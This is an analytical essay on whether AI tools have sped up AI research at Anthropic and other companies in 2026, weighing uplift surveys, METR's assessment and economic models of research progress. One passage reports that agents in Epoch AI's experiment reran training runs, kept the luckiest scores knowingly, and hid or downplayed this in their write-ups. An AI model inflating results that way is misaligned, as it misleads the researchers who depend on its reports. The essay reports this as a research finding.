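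However, Kwa also assumes that AI helps only with coding, which lowers his first estimate. If AI made the other work even 1.3 times as productive, that estimate would rise from 2.83 to about 3.2. He settles on about 2.5 for Anthropic's researchers.

Anthropic's count seems somewhat high as a measure of research, since it covers everyone who merges code, including people who build its products. Together with METR's survey and Greenblatt's guess, it suggests an uplift of between 1.5 and 2.5 at the leading companies in the spring of 2026. No controlled comparison supports that range, but even its lower end is a large change from 2020.

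### Whole research projects

If AI could do research without people, uplift would be the wrong measure, because the number of researchers would no longer limit progress. A recent test of a complete project suggests that models are still well short of this. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a post-training technique and compared the results with a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced this method. Each had no internet access and could use 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one AI chip for about four months.

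GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 per cent after adjusting for the fact that it made training much slower. Sol also seems to have produced the technique by copying existing methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models' write-ups overstated the results. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest scores, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. This is worse for a human colleague than a plain failure, because somebody has to check everything.

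The models lacked more than ideas, since Fable 5 still fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, had probably been trained on the paper, but neither fully matched the original. Astra scored highest, by partly rebuilding the published method. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but abandoned the attempt after several bad results.

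The test is demanding because it compares an agent's single attempt with an idea that had worked well enough to publish, and most human attempts at a new training method fail too. It also covers only one method. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that recent models score much better than models from a year earlier would have.

Agents do much better when the goal is narrow and they can try many times. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In another project, agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones, while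 two researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' solution didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

### How weak researchers can be strong assistants

AI can provide a large uplift even if it can't do research alone. Suppose that without AI, a researcher spends 40 hours of a project choosing what to try and interpreting the results, and 60 hours writing code and running experiments. If AI cuts the 60 hours to 6, the project takes 46 hours instead of 100, an uplift of about 2.2. Working alone, the same AI might choose the wrong experiment and produce nothing useful.

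Even if the coding took no time, the 40 hours of human work would remain, so the uplift in this example could not exceed 2.5. If the researcher has to spend another 15 hours checking for inflated results like those in Epoch AI's experiment, the uplift drops from 2.2 to 1.6.

Anthropic studied sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. The study covered users in general, and AI researchers may delegate more.

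Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked it to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated Claude models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time. A model with that record would be a bad replacement for the researcher, but it's a good source of suggestions when an investigation has stalled, because the researcher can ignore the bad ones.

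Unfinished work from AI tools can also save researchers time. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65 per cent. A report that meets two-thirds of the requirements isn't fit to publish, but an employee may finish it much faster than they could write one from scratch.

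### The share of research that Claude leads

More recent figures suggest that uplift has risen since the spring. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, according to Fortune (2026). That is about $150,000 over a working year, so OpenAI evidently considers the agents valuable. But this spending doesn't imply a huge uplift, because if a researcher costs the company $1 million a year in pay and experiments, a 15 per cent gain in productivity would cover it.

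In September Anthropic began publishing how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude leads 26 per cent of it. The share was below 1 per cent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work in August and did none of it fully autonomously.

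To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from internal records for July and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI shared the work in each category, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Claude models were therefore assessing Claude's own contribution. The records also may not show how much thought a person put into a task before handing it over.

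A share of tasks is also not the same as uplift. Suppose research that would take 100 hours by hand includes 26 hours of work that Claude leads, and that people spend 3 hours supervising it. If AI made no difference to the rest, the total would be 77 hours and the uplift would be 1.3. If AI also made people 1.5 times as fast at the 64 hours of work on which it collaborates, the uplift would be 1.8. If it made them twice as fast at that work, the uplift would be 2.2. Most of the uplift then comes from work that people still lead. The list of tasks also dates from July 2026 and probably includes many that researchers took on only because Claude made them easy, which would make these figures too high.

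The change since February is harder to dismiss than the level, if Anthropic rated both months the same way. Greenblatt's guess, METR's survey and the poll of Anthropic's staff all date from when Claude was just beginning to lead any of this work.

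## Whether AI assistance has raised the pace of progress at Anthropic

If AI tools now do a large part of Anthropic's research, the company's models should be improving faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tests this against Anthropic's internal records. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had become the main reason.

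The comparison period begins in 2024, not 2020. The finding also concerns capability, which depends on training compute as well as algorithms.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined training compute, headcount, records of how staff used AI, and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. METR dated the unreleased models by the day most employees gained access to them, so it could place them on the same timeline as public models, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

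METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's test results. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

The main evidence METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

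| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, one year brings about as much progress as two years did before. But according to Brinsa, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty about which models belong in the fit and how task difficulty is distributed. Different assumptions about difficulty give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

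Few models do well on the hardest tests, so the positions of those tests on the scale are uncertain. If the hardest tests belong closer to the easier ones than the index places them, the newest models have gained fewer points than the index shows. A factor of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the index alone can't establish a doubling. Most of the METR team accepted "about twice" after also considering non-public evidence.

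METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the faster progress. Outsiders had been unable to tell how much of the recent gains came from longer reinforcement learning, but METR saw Anthropic's training compute in each domain, according to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An outside group has therefore checked the most obvious alternative to better algorithms, though only for this one company.

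METR was much less sure how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent by October 2026, and thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

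#### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress. METR has therefore seen estimates of the rate that outsiders have been trying to infer from public benchmarks, but it can't publish them.

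Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Publishing the hidden evidence might not have settled the question because, according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain about it.

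### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

The AECI had already caused an argument in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page explaining the method. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so a model's AECI score can't be compared directly with its public score. Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two joined straight lines to the scores and dividing the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one.

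The estimated increase in pace depended heavily on where the two lines met. When Anthropic joined them at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. When it joined them at Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28-fold. Only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so a single unusually good model could have produced the second figure. Anthropic credited the gains to its human researchers, not to AI.

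Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend, equivalent to about five months of progress at the old pace. Nine days later, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which scored only about 1 point above the trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large. If so, Anthropic might have brought forward a gain from compute that it could not keep repeating. The ordinary score of Opus 4.7 fits that explanation, but it is poor evidence about whether AI helps with research. Nine days would have given Mythos Preview little time to improve another model, even if staff had already been using it internally for a while.

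#### Whether Anthropic was only catching up

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale to compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google. Mythos Preview scored about 161, roughly on the industry trend. Todd adds that this score was probably slightly too high, because Anthropic had tied its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On this view, Anthropic had lagged behind its rivals on the index and was catching up. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the industry for a while, even if progress at the frontier has not sped up.

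A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that Naam's chart contained no new test results and only presented Anthropic's own scores in a different way. The conversion was also rough. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contained more coding and agentic tasks, while the public index depended more on mathematics at the top. If so, a model could be ahead of trend on one index but not the other.

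Naam's comparison still matters for METR's result, because the estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of the later rise is a correction and 1.4 may be closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case rivals' scores exaggerate how capable the best models were before October 2025, and Anthropic's own trend is the better guide.

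Newer models have weakened the idea that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump. Mowshowitz concedes that public models alone could fit such a jump, with no change in pace before or after it. But when METR added recent internal models, the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9, whereas a one-time jump should have made it fall. The result also contradicted some careful forecasts, including Ryan Greenblatt's, which predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

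METR adds that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum. The finding covers only well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade.

### Anthropic's own estimate in August

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 version has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that AI, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, caused the increase.

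In its public risk report that August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

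No measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2. But "not yet 2" suggests to readers that the threshold is some way off, and METR thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

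METR (2026) had raised a similar problem in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, objecting that the company had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before AI could do research alone. It also criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

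### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of capability gains, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

Cotra first assumes that capability follows effective compute and that training compute keeps growing as before. Compute multipliers must then provide all of the extra growth. If training compute used to supply a share s of the growth in effective compute, measured logarithmically, and the overall pace is now P times the old one, then

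speed-up in algorithmic progress = (P − s) / (1 − s).

If P is 2, the result is 2.5 when s is one-third and 3 when s is one-half. Cotra also estimates 2.5 to 3, but uses a range of 2 to 3 because the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. If experiment compute stays on its old path, making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Like Greenblatt, Cotra means staff who work 4 to 9 times faster, not 4 to 9 times as many staff.

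The last step accounts for improvements getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, while Anthropic's human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution must keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the required uplift is now about 10-fold, but calls this very uncertain. That estimate is close to the average 12-fold uplift Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls, which METR considers very loose evidence.

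#### How sensitive the answer is

The standard research equation shows that the third step can change the answer more than the first two. Suppose algorithms used to improve threefold a year and now improve 2.5 times as fast in logarithmic terms, while experiment compute has stayed on its earlier trend. The table shows the uplift needed to sustain the faster pace for different values of r, the returns to research.

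| Time at the faster pace | Uplift needed if r is 1 | Uplift needed if r is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 6 |
| 3 months | 14 | 9 |
| 6 months | 32 | 14 |
| 12 months | 169 | 32 |

An uplift of 10 is therefore reasonable if AI has driven the faster pace for only a few months, which fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. But AI labour could hardly have sustained this pace for the whole year from October 2025, because even with r at 2, that would take an uplift of about 32, far more than staff report. Either something else contributed substantially, or algorithmic progress sped up by less than 2.5 times.

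If uplift at Anthropic was between 1.5 and 2.5 in the spring, as the surveys and code records suggest, Cotra's first two steps give an overall pace only 1.1 to 1.4 times the old one. An uplift of 3 gives a pace about 1.4 to 1.5 times the old one. By the same steps, researchers would have to be working as if ten times faster for AI alone to have doubled the pace.

People disagree even more about how much labour matters. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, estimated that an uplift of about 5 would double overall progress, whereas Anthropic's spring estimate was about 40. A figure of 40 makes sense if progress rises with about the fourth root of labour rather than the square root. Even a true uplift of 12 would then raise the overall pace only about 1.4- to 1.6-fold. If Anthropic's spring estimate was right, AI labour alone is unlikely to explain a doubling.

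Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound as better models speed up the work on their successors, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the pace will keep rising only if uplift grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. The table shows how hard that condition could be to meet if r is near 1.

### The role of experiment compute

Cotra's second step holds experiment compute to its old path. Karthik Tadepalli, who also built the model of AI research in GovAI's paper, thinks Anthropic would have had every reason to increase it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

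software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45.

If AI triples what researchers can do but the company buys no more chips, each additional unit of compute becomes about 1.8 (3^0.55) times as valuable, because researchers have more good ideas to test. If chips cost the same as before, the company should keep adding them until R&D compute has tripled too. Progress is then 3 times as fast (3^0.55 × 3^0.45). In logarithmic terms, AI accounts for 55 per cent of the increase and compute for 45 per cent.

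Applying this split to the 80 per cent of the acceleration that METR credits to AI attributes 44 per cent of the total to AI and 36 per cent to R&D compute. Other causes account for the remaining 20 per cent.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out. Denain and Wu found that final training runs take only a minority of R&D compute. A company can therefore run far more experiments without making its released models larger. Some of what Anthropic's staff told METR also supports Tadepalli. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, one researcher described being limited by ideas and compute, and no longer by code.

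#### Objections to the 44 per cent

The argument assumes that Anthropic can buy or reassign chips at a steady price. If each additional chip costs more than the last, the company will stop well short of tripling its compute, and AI's share will be larger. Barlark reports that, by Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share reaches 80 per cent only if the marginal cost of compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling, which would mean Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment. Tadepalli considers this implausible because leading companies constantly review how they use their chips.

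METR's figure would also hold if the exponent for labour were much larger. But if companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, it should be below 0.55, because staff cost them less than R&D compute.

Spending figures provide a rough test of whether the predicted increase happened. Compute can help explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before, because its usual growth already contributed to the old pace. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and about $6 billion in the first half of 2026. The midpoints of those periods are nine months apart, so spending was growing about 4.2-fold a year. You's estimate for the growth in Anthropic's total compute spending since 2023 is about fourfold a year. R&D compute therefore seems to have stayed close to the old trend up to June 2026.

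In the third quarter, however, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, more than its compute bill for the first half of the year. If R&D kept its share of compute, R&D compute was about 1.3 times its previous trend by then. With an exponent of 0.45, that would make progress only about 12 per cent faster. R&D compute would have to be about 1.7 times its trend to account for 36 per cent of a doubling in the pace of progress.

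These figures support a smaller role for compute than Tadepalli proposes, but they don't refute the argument. Anthropic may have moved chips from final training runs to experiments, which would not change the R&D total. On the other hand, customers may have used most of the compute added in the third quarter, and some of the spending may reflect higher chip prices. Todd reported in the spring that chip rental prices had risen 30 per cent in four months. Monthly records of experiment compute since 2024 would settle most of these questions.

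Part of the dispute is about which gains to attribute to AI. If Anthropic bought chips only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra experiments. METR's 80 per cent may include both. But a limit on R&D compute would remove the extra experiments and leave the AI tools in place, so Tadepalli's split is more useful to someone considering such a limit. Neither way of attributing the gains changes the measured pace of algorithmic progress, which includes new methods whether AI, new staff or more chips helped find them.

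### What a doubled pace means for algorithms

If faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than capability growth did. The formula from Cotra's first step gives a range for each of METR's estimates. The last column assumes that algorithmic progress at Anthropic previously cut the compute needed threefold a year, which is the older estimate for the industry.

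| Overall pace relative to 2024–2025 | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Yearly factor, if it was 3 before |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times | 3.5 to 3.7 |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 6 to 7 |
| 1.9 times | 2.4 to 2.8 times | 13 to 22 |
| 2.9 times | 3.9 to 4.8 times | 69 to 195 |

The speed-up applies to the logarithm of the yearly factor, so doubling the pace turns a threefold yearly saving into a ninefold one. The high values would be extraordinary. At 195 times a year, Anthropic could match an October 2025 model in October 2026 with about half a per cent of the compute. METR's redacted estimates of algorithmic progress could immediately confirm or rule out such numbers.

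These conversions assume that a point on the AECI takes the same multiple of effective compute at the top of the scale as lower down. If points at the top take a smaller multiple, the true speed-up is smaller. Scores can also rise because a model does more computation for each answer, and METR's published conclusion about compute covers only training. Anthropic's researchers may also have focused on the kinds of tasks the index covers, which would make progress on the index faster than progress in general.

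Even so, the evidence for faster algorithmic progress is better here than in public benchmark trends, because METR saw the compute figures. The smaller speed-ups in the table are more plausible than the larger ones, since they fit better with the pooled estimate of 1.4 for all developers and with the modest uplift figures from the spring.

#### The link to 2020 and to other companies

Anthropic did not exist in 2020, and METR's comparison begins only in March 2024. The public index was already rising faster in 2024 and 2025 than in the two years before, so METR used a high baseline. If algorithms were improving at least as fast in that period as around 2020, Anthropic's progress in 2026 is faster than the 2020 rate even at the low end of METR's range. That assumption depends on the older estimates, and METR's work adds no evidence for it.

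The result may not carry over to other companies. The pooled factor of 1.4 includes Anthropic's own models, so it isn't an estimate for its rivals, which could have sped up by less or not at all. The best public scores rose in a nearly straight line until September 2026, with no clear second acceleration. OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, and its unreleased models may be further ahead than its public ones. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but a company with fewer chips for experiments could reach one sooner.
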